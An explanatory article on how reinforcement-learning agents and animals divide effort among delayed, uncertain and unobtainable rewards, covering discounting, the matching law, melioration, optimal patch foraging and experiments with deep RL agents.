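# How learned AI agents divide effort among delayed, uncertain and unobtainable rewards

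## What does it mean for a learned agent to divide its effort?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and its surroundings (the environment) return a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and, more recently, write text and computer code. Most of these agents have several ways to earn reward, and any effort they put into one is unavailable for the others. Psychologists had studied the same problem in pigeons and rats for decades before anyone trained a language model, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

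### The loop

In a simple example, an agent can work at one of three sources in each time step. The quick source gives 1 point immediately. The slow source gives 5 points, but only after four uninterrupted steps of work, and an agent that leaves early gets nothing and has to start again. The empty source never gives any points. The agent doesn't know any of this at the start.

At each step, the agent observes its situation, called its state, which here is the number of steps it has already put into the slow source. It then picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, often zero, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning consists of changes to this policy. An untrained agent might give each source a third of its steps.

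Algorithms change the policy in two main ways. Some keep a running estimate of what each action brings, and after each try they move the estimate part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (result − old estimate)

The policy then favours whichever action has the highest estimate. Other algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They make the action just taken more likely, and the alternatives less likely, when the reward is above the recent average, and do the reverse when it is below. The two kinds of algorithm can end up dividing effort differently in the same task.

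Both also need to explore, since an agent that always takes the action that looks best may never find out that another is better. A common method is to take the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. With three sources, such an agent chooses its favourite about 93% of the time, however long it trains. Some of the effort that a learning agent puts into poor sources therefore serves to gather information and doesn't show that the agent prefers them.

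### Return and average reward

Whether an agent divides its effort well depends on how its rewards are added up. The most common measure is the return, the total reward that follows a decision, usually with later rewards given less weight.

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives one purely mathematical reason for discounting, which is that an undiscounted sum can grow without limit in a task with no end. Discounting also makes a reward count for more when the agent reaches it sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1.0 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.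 The survey also gives a more intuitive interpretation, in which there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step.

The choice of γ can reverse the ranking of the same two sources. Over four steps with γ = 0.9, the quick source is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44, and the slow source is worth 5 × 0.73, or about 3.65. With γ = 0.5, the quick source is worth about 1.88 and the slow source about 0.63.

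One can also drop discounting and use the average reward per step over an unlimited run. By that measure, the quick source earns 1 point per step and the slow source 1.25. Waiting lowers the average only by using up steps. Average reward suits work that goes on indefinitely. When the work breaks into separate episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, a plain sum of the rewards in each episode is often enough.

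### What counts as effort

Effort here means whatever limited resource the agent devotes to a source of reward, and does not imply strain. The resource is choices for a program with a row of buttons, time steps for a game-playing agent, and practice episodes for an agent that sets its own practice goals. For a language model, it is usually tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

How evenly an agent appears to divide its effort depends on whether effort is counted in choices or steps. Suppose one choice commits the agent to a four-step job at the slow source for 5 points, while the quick source returns 1 point in one step. The slow source then returns five times as much per choice, but only 1.25 times as much per step. Two people could both count the same run correctly and still disagree about how lopsided the agent's behaviour was, because they used different units.

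In many training runs, engineers rather than the agent divide the effort, by deciding how many practice episodes each task gets. An agent may be very bad at a task simply because it has had little practice at it. In that case, its poor performance reflects the engineers' schedule and is very little evidence about the agent's policy.

### Late, by chance, or never

A delayed reward will come if the agent does what the source requires, and only the timing is in question. An uncertain reward comes with some probability, perhaps immediately. The standard treatment weights it by that probability, so a one-in-four chance of 4 points counts as 1 point. A reward can be both delayed and uncertain.

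An unobtainable reward is one that the agent cannot get, and this can be so for three reasons:

- The source never pays, whatever anyone does. The empty source is like this.
- The reward lies beyond the agent's present skill. A chess program that still loses to beginners will earn nothing from a prize for beating grandmasters.
- The agent lacks the means. A coding agent may know exactly how to read a file and have no password for the server that holds it.

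An agent may receive a string of zero rewards because it lacks skill, because it lacks a password, or because the source never gives a reward. These cases call for different responses, since practice can fix only a lack of skill.

The agent also isn't told what kind of source it is dealing with. For the first three steps, the slow source looks exactly like the empty one. A source that gives a reward once in a thousand tries on average is even harder to recognize, because about 90% of the time it will give nothing in the first hundred tries. An agent that then gives up on it has reasonably but wrongly inferred that the source is empty.

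### How sources respond to use

Some sources give a reward with the same probability on every try, whatever the agent did before, as a slot machine does. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule. Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, analysed data from monkeys that chose between two shapes on a screen. The better shape gave juice with a probability of, for example, 80%, and the worse one 20%. These probabilities swapped from time to time without warning, but between swaps the monkeys' choices did not affect them.

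The same authors also analysed mice that licked one of two tubes for baited water rewards. A baited reward appears at random and then waits until the agent collects it. In the procedure described in *Bayesian deterministic decision making*, an empty source gains a reward with some fixed probability at the start of each trial, and a source that already holds one keeps it. When the agent chooses a source that holds a reward, it collects the reward and empties the source. This is a variable-interval schedule, because rewards become available through the passage of time.

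Baiting makes occasional visits to the worse source worthwhile, which they never are at fixed odds. Suppose the rich tube gains water with a probability of 40% per trial and the poor tube with 10%, one of the pairings the mice faced. If a mouse empties the poor tube and then leaves it alone, the tube holds water after n trials with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. By the fifth trial this is 41%, slightly higher than the 40% chance at a rich tube the mouse emptied on the previous trial.

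A baited source is a simple case of a depleting source, one that collection runs down and time refills. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, sort depleting sources by what starts the wait for a refill. If a shop worker restocks a shelf when it runs out, each collection starts the wait. A pail left out for rain fills according to the weather, whether or not anyone checks it. At a beehive, every visit scares off the bees and restarts the wait, even if the visitor leaves without honey, so visiting more often can bring in less honey.

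For all such sources, how an agent can schedule its visits depends on what its situation includes. An agent that keeps track of its last visit can time the next one, while an agent without that memory can only set an average number of visits per hundred steps.

### Four rules for dividing choices

Maximising means dividing effort so that total reward is as high as the task allows. Some of the animal literature, such as *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm*, uses the word more narrowly to mean choosing the likelier option every time. The two senses describe the same behaviour when the odds are fixed, but not when rewards wait to be collected. In that case, an animal that always chooses the likelier tube misses the water waiting in the other one.

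Matching means giving each source a share of choices equal to its share of the reward obtained. It goes back to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his work with pigeons, which Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and absolute strength of response*, reported. If N is the number of choices that a source received and I is the income from it, then for every source a

Nₐ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ) = Iₐ / (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

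Suppose an animal makes 80 choices on the left and 20 on the right, and collects 24 rewards on the left and 6 on the right. The left receives 80% of the choices and provides 80% of the rewards, so the animal matches. Income per choice is also the same on both sides, since 24/80 and 6/20 are both 0.3. Rearranging the formula gives the same Iₐ/Nₐ for every source in use, so matching amounts to equal return per choice. This second form is often more useful because it shows that matching concerns average returns, not what one more choice would bring.

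The qualifier "in use" also matters, because an agent that spends every step at the quick source makes 100% of its choices there and gets 100% of its income there, so it satisfies the law trivially. Real animals come close to matching in many settings, and a generalised form of the law fits the foraging of wild pied wagtails, according to *The active time model of concurrent choice*. When animals deviate from the law, they usually undermatch, which means that the better option gets a smaller share of choices than its share of reward. Trepka and colleagues found undermatching in both the mice and the monkeys.

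Probability matching, which differs from the matching law, means choosing each option in proportion to its chance of reward. If two options have reward chances of 80% and 20%, a probability matcher picks the better one 80% of the time and wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of its tries. Always choosing the better option wins 80%. The probability matcher also breaks the matching law, which requires equal returns per choice, because one option returns 0.8 and the other 0.2. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against confusing the two rules and point out that the maximiser obeys the matching law at fixed odds.

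Melioration describes a process, where matching describes a result. A meliorating agent shifts effort towards whichever source currently returns more per choice, without regard to how the shift changes later returns. In the words that *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* quotes from Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan, "behaviour shifts toward higher local rates of reinforcement". For two sources they wrote this as

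dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

where p₁ is the share of choices going to source 1, v₁ and v₂ are the current returns from the two sources, and f is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The shares stop moving when the returns are equal, which is matching, or when one source has taken everything. *Matching provides efficient decisions* treats melioration as matching done over and over, with each round of effort following what the last round brought in. In its simulations a second round raised average performance from 90.2% to 92.0% of the possible maximum, and further rounds added almost nothing.

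### How a language model fits the loop

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token. It is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of existing writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model receives a task and writes an answer, or often several. A grader gives each answer a numerical score. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key, or a second model trained to predict human ratings. The algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely.

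For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Reward often comes only once, after the last of thousands of tokens. A language-model agent is a language model that can also use tools. Some of its tokens form commands to run a program or search the web, and the results are added to the text.

Training normally stops before people use the model. After that, the policy stays fixed and the model receives no reward. When an experimenter offers a model $50 today or $100 in a year, the offer is only text, and the model's answer doesn't change its weights. Results from such tests are evidence about the behavior that training produced and don't show the agent learning from money.

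### Objective, behaviour and aim

"The agent maximises reward" can be a claim about the training algorithm, the trained policy's behaviour, or the policy's goal. Arguments in this area often go wrong because the meaning changes partway through.

Suppose engineers train the three-source agent with γ = 0.9 and it ends up working at the quick source on every step. The code shows that the algorithm optimises the discounted return, and by that standard the slow source was better. Counting the policy's choices shows that 100% of them went to the quick source. This mismatch between objective and behaviour can arise from a lack of experience. An agent that picks at random will give the slow source four steps in a row only once in 81 attempts, so the algorithm may have had very few 5-point payments to learn from. A mismatch can also come from the learning rule itself. Sakai and Fukai proved that a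 rule which seeks the highest average reward, but ignores how past choices affect present payoffs, settles into matching.

Counting an agent's choices does not show whether its policy aims at anything. An aim here means an outcome that the policy represents and selects actions to bring about. If this agent's policy is a table of a few probabilities, it cannot represent an outcome, and saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand. A large language model is a harder case because it can hold beliefs, or something that functions like them, about what its grader rewards, and it can act on them. Whether trained models do this or merely repeat what earned reward in training is disputed. The two possibilities can produce identical choices throughout training and differ only when the grader or the task changes.

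## Which division of effort earns the most, and do trained agents find it?

Judging how well an agent divides its effort requires knowing the most that any policy could have earned in the same task. For simple sources, a short calculation gives this maximum, which depends heavily on how the source responds to use. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations here maximise average reward per step and assume that the agent knows what kind of source it faces.

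### Fixed odds

Suppose one option pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, independently on every trial. An agent that sends a share p of its choices to the better option earns on average

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

points per trial. This is a straight line, so every choice moved to the better option adds the same amount and the agent should move all of them. Always choosing the better option earns 0.70 per trial. Probability matching, with p = 0.7, earns 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.50 of an agent that flips a coin.

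A learning agent that explores by picking a random option 10% of the time ends up choosing the better option with probability p = 0.95 and earns 0.68, which is 0.02 below the maximum. If the odds never change, it would earn more by exploring less and less as it gathers evidence. If the odds sometimes swap, giving up 0.02 may be reasonable because exploring helps the agent notice the swap.

### Baited sources

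Now suppose both sources are baited. On each trial, the first source fills with probability 0.3 if it is empty, and the second with probability 0.1. An agent that always chooses the first source earns 0.300 per trial, but it almost certainly leaves a reward uncollected at the second.

Suppose the agent visits the second source on every fifth trial instead. By then the second source holds a reward with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The first source has also gained from the agent's absence. On the trial after the detour it has had two chances to fill and holds a reward with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. On the other three visits the probability is 0.3. Five trials therefore bring in

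0.41 + 0.51 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.82

rewards, or about 0.364 per trial, which is 21% more than the agent earned by staying put.

The detour is cheap because the agent gives up 0.3 of a reward at the first source and gets 0.21 of it back on the next trial. The net price is 0.09. An agent that makes the detour once every k trials earns

0.3 + (1 − 0.9ᵏ − 0.09)/k

per trial. This comes to 0.350 at k = 2, 0.3635 at k = 4, 0.3639 at k = 5 and 0.356 at k = 10. Five is the best interval, but only just. An agent that simply picks whichever source is likelier to hold a reward at that moment would go to the second source every fourth trial and lose almost nothing.

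On the five-trial schedule, the second source gets 20% of the choices and supplies about 22.5% of the rewards. This is only approximately matching, because the average reward per choice is 0.41 at the second source and 0.35 at the first.

Matching is exactly optimal for an agent that can't remember its last visits and so chooses each source with some fixed probability p per trial. A source with baiting chance λ (lambda) then holds a reward on a fraction

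b = λ / (λ + p(1 − λ))

of visits, and brings in p × b rewards per trial. Raising p slightly raises that income at the rate b². The agent can therefore gain by shifting choices between two sources until b² is the same at both, which means that b, the return per choice, is the same at both. In this example the agent should choose the second source 20.6% of the time, and it earns 0.351 per trial. Remembering the last visit adds about 4% to that.

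This result underlies the common claim that animals that match are behaving optimally. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* describes a baited task in which monkeys looked at one of two coloured targets to get water, and it limits the claim to probabilistic strategies and constant baiting rates. In the experiment, the rates changed without warning, typically every 100 to 200 trials, but the matching law still described the monkeys' choices adequately. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* calls matching optimal or near-optimal in such tasks. Under either claim, an agent that matches in a baited task gives up very little reward, so its matching is weak evidence that it fails to maximise. In other tasks, matching can lose a lot of reward, and a learning rule of the kind Sakai and Fukai analysed can still settle into it.

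### Patches that run down

Ecologists usually study depletion with patches, such as berry bushes or flowers. A forager can stay in a patch as the food runs low, or travel to a fresh one and earn nothing on the way.

Let g(t) be the total reward from t steps in a patch, and τ (tau) the travel time to the next. If all patches are alike, the long-run average is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

An extra moment in the patch raises this average only if the patch's current rate, g′(t), is higher than the average itself. An exam mark affects a student's average in the same way. At the best leaving time the derivative of R is zero, which gives

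g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

A forager should leave a patch when its current rate of reward there falls to its long-run average rate. Eric Charnov published this rule, the marginal value theorem, in 1976.

If a patch yields 10(1 − e^(−t/5)) points after t steps, its current rate starts at 2 points per step and falls as 2e^(−t/5). When travel takes 5 steps, the two sides of the equation are equal at t ≈ 5.7, when the forager has taken 68% of the patch and averages 0.64 points per step. When travel takes 20 steps, the best stay is about 9.7 steps, and the forager takes 86% of the patch and averages 0.29 points per step. Longer travel makes it worth staying longer in a depleted patch because it lowers the average rate the forager could get by leaving.

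Leaving too early lowers average reward more than leaving too late by the same number of steps. With 5 steps of travel, the loss is about 5.5% for leaving two steps early and about 2.7% for leaving two steps late. A forager unsure when to leave should therefore lean towards staying, and a slight tendency to overstay is only weak evidence of bad foraging.

The rule also works when patches differ. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general version, in which both searching and travelling can use up energy. The forager leaves every type of patch when its current rate falls to the long-run average over all of them. It stays longer in rich patches because their rates take longer to fall that far. It should skip any patch that starts below the average, even though the patch contains food.

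All this assumes that the forager knows the average in advance. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a forager that has to learn about its environment while feeding in it, where each item found lowers the rate of finding the next. The forager can infer a patch's initial richness from the widening gaps between finds, so at high rates it learns that richness up to about three times as fast as it would without depletion. At low rates the advantage disappears because the forager has to keep replacing exhausted patches.

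A forager can learn what fraction of patches are rich only by visiting more of them; depletion doesn't help. To learn this, it should leave even good patches early, but while it has little experience, that conflicts with eating as much as possible. The best leaving rule also depends on how much patches differ in richness. If they are much alike, the forager should leave after finding a certain number of items. If richness varies by more than about a quarter, it does better to leave when too much time has passed since its last find, because a long gap then indicates a poor patch.

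### A source that may never pay

When a source may never give a reward, the agent has to decide when to give up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the source can give one. If it can, each try succeeds with probability 0.2. The reward is worth 10, the agent can collect it only once, and each try subtracts 0.5 from its total.

A working source produces n failures in a row with probability 0.8ⁿ, and a dead one does so with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source works after n failures is

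0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

The next try earns an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points times this probability. Each try also deducts 0.5 points, so trying again is worthwhile only while the probability is at least 25%. The probability starts at 50%, drops to 44% after one failure and 29% after four, and reaches 24.7% after five, so the agent should stop then. It only needs to consider the next try, because each failure lowers the probability further.

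This policy earns about 1.27 points per source on average, even though it walks away from a working source 33% of the time.

The stopping point moves a lot with the assumptions:

- If the prize is worth 20, the agent should persist for nine failures.
- If the agent starts out thinking there is less than a 25% chance that the source works, it shouldn't try even once.
- If a first success also opens up 50 further tries at the same odds, each worth 1.5 points after costs, the agent should persist for sixteen failures.

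The last case is probably closer to most real searches, in which finding out that something works is worth more than the first reward. When a language-model agent keeps retrying a command, each try uses tokens, and a command that fails because of a missing permission is a dead source, meaning that retrying it will never produce a reward.

### Sources that pay only after long investment

The giving-up rule above assumes that the hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That doesn't hold for skills, because a beginner may get no reward during a long period of practice and a great deal afterwards.

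*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) models this with two options and a fixed number of steps, T. The stable option gives 1 point per step. The striving option gives nothing for its first θ (theta) steps, and the agent doesn't know θ. After that, its reward per step rises steadily with slope α (alpha). Alternating between the two has no benefit, because striving first earns at least as much and may reveal the reward sooner. The policy is therefore defined by one number, the step s at which an agent that has seen no reward from striving switches permanently to the stable option.

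Blum and colleagues first consider an agent that wants to do as well as possible relative to the best result available in hindsight. Computer scientists call this fraction the competitive ratio. Two things can go badly wrong for an agent that gives up at s:

- The striving option never pays. The agent earns T − s, when it could have had T.
- The striving option starts paying just after the agent leaves. The agent again earns T − s, when it could have had α(T − s)²/2.

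Giving up later makes the first outcome worse and the second less bad. The best compromise makes the two ratios equal, which gives

s = T − √(2T/α)

The agent doesn't know α either, so it uses a guess. In this version of the model, grit means optimism about α, and a grittier agent persists for longer. Suppose T is 100 and the true slope is 1. An agent that guesses 0.25 gives up at step 72, one that guesses correctly gives up at step 86, and one that guesses 4 gives up at step 93. Their total rewards depend on when the payoff begins:

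| Payoff begins at step | Guess 0.25 | Guess 1 (correct) | Guess 4 | Never tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 100 |
| 80 | 28 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 90 | 28 | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| 97 | 28 | 14 | 7 | 100 |

Extra grit helps when the payoff begins shortly before the grittier agent would have given up, and hurts when the payoff begins later. Blum and colleagues point out that, oddly, the most pessimistic agent in the third row beats the one with the correct guess. The pessimistic agent correctly expected to get little from striving, but its reason was wrong.

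In the bottom two rows of the last column, every agent that tried earned less than one that never tried. The correct guesser spends 86 of its 100 steps earning nothing to guarantee only 14% of the best possible reward. This suggests a more basic problem with the competitive ratio, which protects against the worst case but does not account for how likely that case is. An agent with good reason to think the payoff would never come should not behave this way.

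Blum and colleagues also analyse an agent that does use probabilities. It starts with a belief about when the payoff will begin, including some chance of never, and updates that belief after each empty step. It gives up once the stable option is worth more than carrying on. Because an early payoff is so valuable in this model, even a small chance can justify another step. The chance that the payoff is about to begin needs to be only about 1 in 4,900 with 100 steps left, rising to about 1 in 41 with 10 steps left. Agents whose beliefs formed a bell curve centred on step 25 persisted longer when they were less certain of when the payoff would begin, although this effect levelled off.

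Persistence can also depend on whether an agent has enough points to keep striving. In one variant, each step of striving subtracts 1 point and the agent's total may never go below zero, so it has to spend every second step earning points from the stable option. With T at 100 and a slope of 1, it gives up at step 86 as before but has spent only 43 steps striving. An agent whose losses someone else covers can strive for all 86 steps. Judged by behaviour alone, the second agent would look twice as gritty, although the two differ only in whether their losses are covered.

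The model has only two options, one of which never improves. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, treats it as a special case of a wider problem with k options, each of which gives more reward the longer the agent has used it. In the worst case, no method can guarantee more than roughly 1/√k of the best possible reward, which is on the order of a tenth for 100 options. An agent may therefore fall well short of the optimum because it had no way to tell in time which option was worth practising.

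### Waiting before choosing

An agent may also have to make a final choice between a known reward and one it is still learning about. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) places the two rewards at opposite ends of a line. The agent moves along the line, receives noisy readings of the uncertain reward at set times, and is penalized for both movement and delay.

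Another reading is useful only if it might change the agent's choice. If σ (sigma) is the typical error of a single reading, then after j readings the next one can raise the expected final reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

The gain is this large only when the two options look equally good, and it shrinks with every reading, while the cost of waiting for another reading stays the same. In one example, σ is 0.5 and each wait costs 0.05. Reaching the chosen reward costs at most 0.0253, and subtracting this from the cost of waiting, to be safe, leaves about 0.0247. The possible gain is 0.0267 after seven readings and 0.0235 after eight, so waiting for a ninth cannot be worthwhile. Eight readings is an upper limit, and the best policy may well commit much sooner. The proof also requires each wait to cost more than the maximum cost of reaching a reward.

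In the simulations, delay was most often optimal when the two rewards were close together relative to the noise and waiting carried little penalty. With a known reward of 1, when the agent estimated the uncertain reward at 1.90 after two readings, it went straight for the uncertain reward. When its estimate was 0.85, it moved towards the known reward but put off the final decision until the third reading.

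If readings get more accurate closer to the uncertain reward, the best policy sometimes moves towards it to get a better reading, even while the known one looks better on current estimates. In those cases, someone who inferred the agent's preference from its direction of travel would pick the wrong reward.

### Do trained foragers leave at the right time?

Patch foraging is a good test for trained agents because the marginal value theorem gives the optimal time to leave a patch. It is also fairly hard, because to leave at the right time an agent has to compare its current rate of reward with its average over a much longer period, and accept no reward while it travels.

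*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on neural-network agents, which moved around a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres across, containing two patches. A patch gave 1/30 of a point on the first step, and the reward fell by about 1% with each further step inside. Entering one patch immediately refilled the other. Each patch darkened from white to black as it ran down, so the agents could see its current reward rate and didn't have to work it out.

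The researchers trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The agents had a memory, but the algorithm was model-free, meaning that they learned from the results of their actions without learning to predict what the world would do next. Patches were 5 to 12 metres apart in training and 6, 8, 10 or 12 metres apart in the tests.

On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps and then travelled for about 58 steps without reward. As the theorem predicts, they stayed longer when patches were farther apart, by about 10 steps for each extra metre. But they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem's leaving time.

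The theorem gives the leaving time that maximises average reward, but the training algorithm maximised discounted return. Leaving a patch means giving up a small reward now for a larger one after the journey, and discounting reduces the value of the later reward. In the worked patch with 5 steps of travel, a discount factor of 0.9 lengthens the best stay from 5.7 steps to about 6.9. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time for each agent's own discount factor. Measured against those times, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Discounting therefore accounts for about 94% of the average error. Agents with discount factors closer to 1 also came closer to the undiscounted optimum, as expected if discounting caused the overstaying.

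The average makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. Even after the correction, they stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres, and these errors partly cancelled out. The agents adjusted to distance, but not by enough. The benchmark was also lenient. The researchers calculated it from each agent's own travel time and, for the undiscounted comparison, its own average reward, so an agent would not be penalised for wandering between patches. The result is good evidence that these agents timed their departures sensibly given how they moved, but weaker evidence about whether they earned as much as they could have.

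Overstaying is also common in animals. Wispinski and colleagues cite studies in which human mushroom gatherers, birds, fish and bees left patches at about the right time, and others in which people and animals stayed too long in computerised laboratory tasks. In some of the laboratory studies, allowing for discounting or attitudes to risk explained much of the overstaying, as it did for the trained agents. It is unclear why people would discount in the laboratory but apparently not while gathering mushrooms.

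### Does an agent need a model of the world?

Fonseca and colleagues, whose general version of the theorem appeared above, argue that good foraging comes from the ability to predict. They built a two-dimensional world with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart and rewards that again fell by about 1% per step. They compared two model-free training algorithms, PPO and R2D2, with DreamerV2, which learns a world model. This network predicts the agent's next observation and reward, and DreamerV2 improves its policy on sequences that the network generates.

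R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task. DreamerV2 stayed in each patch for close to the optimal number of steps at all four distances, though it tended to overstay slightly in at least three of them. PPO stayed far too long. The optimum lay outside the middle half of its results at every distance, and its average stay was longest in the layout where it should have been shortest. PPO also took roundabout routes between patches, while DreamerV2 mostly went straight.

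The experiment is too small to support the researchers' claim that DreamerV2 succeeded entirely because of its world model. They ran each algorithm three times and didn't tune any of them, and the algorithms differed in many respects besides the world model. An untuned PPO agent that fails after 1.5 million steps may just need more training or better settings.

The earlier experiment also contradicts any strong version of the claim, because Wispinski and colleagues' agents came close to the discounted optimum on average without a world model. They trained for 80 times as many steps, in a different environment, so the two results are compatible if a world model mainly helps an agent learn faster. Kilpatrick and El Hady reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, a forager that represents its environment collects significantly more than one that learns a leaving rule from reward alone,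 but it loses this advantage if its assumptions about depletion are badly wrong.

Fonseca and colleagues calculated their optimum without discounting, so they didn't test how much discounting contributed to DreamerV2's overstaying. It probably contributed little, because the agent's discount factor was 0.995 and the journeys were short. At the widest spacing, with one step of travel per square, discounting lengthens the best stay only from about 40 steps to about 41. Any larger overstay would need another cause, such as randomness in the agent's choice of actions or errors in what it had learned.

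## Why do some learning rules match rewards instead of maximising them?

Some learning rules settle on a division of effort that earns less reward than the agent could get, and more practice doesn't correct it. Sakai and Fukai identified one cause. If a rule doesn't account for how the agent's own past choices change the reward from each option, it settles on matching.

### Direct and indirect effects

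Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability p and option 2 with probability 1 − p, independently on every trial. If v₁ and v₂ are the average rewards on trials when it chooses each option, its average reward over all trials is

R = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂

The best p is the one at which a small change in p no longer raises R. By the product rule from calculus, the effect of a small increase in p is

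dR/dp = (v₁ − v₂) + (p·dv₁/dp + (1 − p)·dv₂/dp)

The first bracket is the direct effect. Raising p moves some choices from option 2 to option 1, and each of those choices now yields v₁ instead of v₂. The second bracket is the indirect effect. Choosing option 1 more often may change the rewards from both options, as it would with berry bushes but not with slot machines, and that change applies to all of the agent's choices.

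A maximiser stops when the direct and indirect effects add up to zero. A learner that ignores the indirect effect stops when the direct effect alone is zero. This happens when v₁ = v₂, meaning both options give the same return per choice, which is matching. The learner can also stop at p = 0 or p = 1, where the matching law holds trivially.

The same argument works for any number of options. The choice probabilities add up to one, so the learner can choose one option more often only by choosing others less often. If two options in use had different returns, moving a few choices from the worse to the better would have a positive direct effect, so the learner would keep shifting its choices. It can stop only when every option in use has the same return. The argument doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or reward schedule.

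It also explains why matching works so well with baited sources. When two baited sources return the same per choice, an extra visit to one lowers its return per choice, summed over all visits to it, by exactly as much as the missed visit raises the other's. These changes cancel, so the indirect effect is zero at the matching point and ignoring it does no harm.

### An example in which matching loses to a coin flip

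Sakai and Fukai built a task in which the indirect effect is large. There are two options, and the chance of a 1-point reward depends on the current choice and the one before it:

| | Previous choice was 1 | Previous choice was 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 now | 0 | 1 |
| Choose 2 now | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Option 1 always pays if the agent has just chosen option 2, and never pays twice in a row. Choosing option 1 also lowers the next reward from option 2. If the agent picks option 1 with probability p on every trial, then

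v₁ = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

v₂ = 0.2 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.2p

The direct effect is v₁ − v₂ = 0.6 − 0.8p. Each unit increase in p lowers v₁ by 1 and v₂ by 0.2, so the indirect effect is −p − 0.2(1 − p) = −0.2 − 0.8p.

| Share of choices to option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Average reward | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
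| 25% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The best fixed probability of choosing option 1 is 25%, where the two effects cancel and the agent earns 0.45 per trial. A learner that ignores the indirect effect won't stay there, because option 1 yields more than twice as much per choice as option 2. As the learner chooses option 1 more often, both options yield less, but option 1 stays ahead until its share reaches 75%, where both yield 0.25. The learner then earns less than an agent that flips a coin or one that always picks option 2.

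An agent that ignores its last choice can average at most 0.45. Strictly alternating between the two options raises the average to 0.60, because the agent earns 1 each time it chooses option 1 and 0.2 each time it chooses option 2.

### Which algorithms matched

Sakai and Fukai ran five algorithms on this task, none of which could see the previous choice. Four of them matched:

- The actor-critic keeps a preference for each option and a running estimate of average reward. It strengthens the preference for the option just chosen when the reward beats the estimate, and weakens it when the reward falls short.
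- The direct actor adjusts its preferences from the reward without the running estimate.
- Melioration works here from running estimates of what each option returns.
- Local matching gives each option a share of choices equal to its share of recent income.

The fifth, Q-learning without state, did not match. It estimates the reward from each action and converts these estimates into choice probabilities, here with a soft-max rule that depends only on the difference between the two estimates. At the matching point the estimates are equal, so soft-max gives a 50:50 split. Matching in this task needs 75:25, so the agent can't stay there. The actor-critic can, because it stores its preferences separately from its estimate of reward and stops changing them once the returns are equal.

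This doesn't mean that Q-learning took the indirect effect into account. A setting called β (beta) controls how strongly soft-max favours the higher estimate. If β is 4 and learning is slow, the equations above predict that the agent will settle on choosing option 1 about 61% of the time, with an average reward of about 0.35. That beats matching only because soft-max pulls choices towards an even split, which happens to be the right direction in this task. At β = 32, the simulated agent eventually chose only option 2, probably because a few bad results had lowered its estimate for option 1 so far that it stopped trying that option and couldn't find out that it had recovered.

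An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it matches. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* formalises melioration itself as Q-learning without state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, instead of using soft-max. This version can keep both options in regular use only while their estimates stay nearly equal. The same paper points out that such Q-learning reliably finds the best option if exploration fades slowly enough and the average reward depends only on the current choice. Under the second condition, a choice has no indirect effects that the algorithm could miss.

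### Learning from covariance

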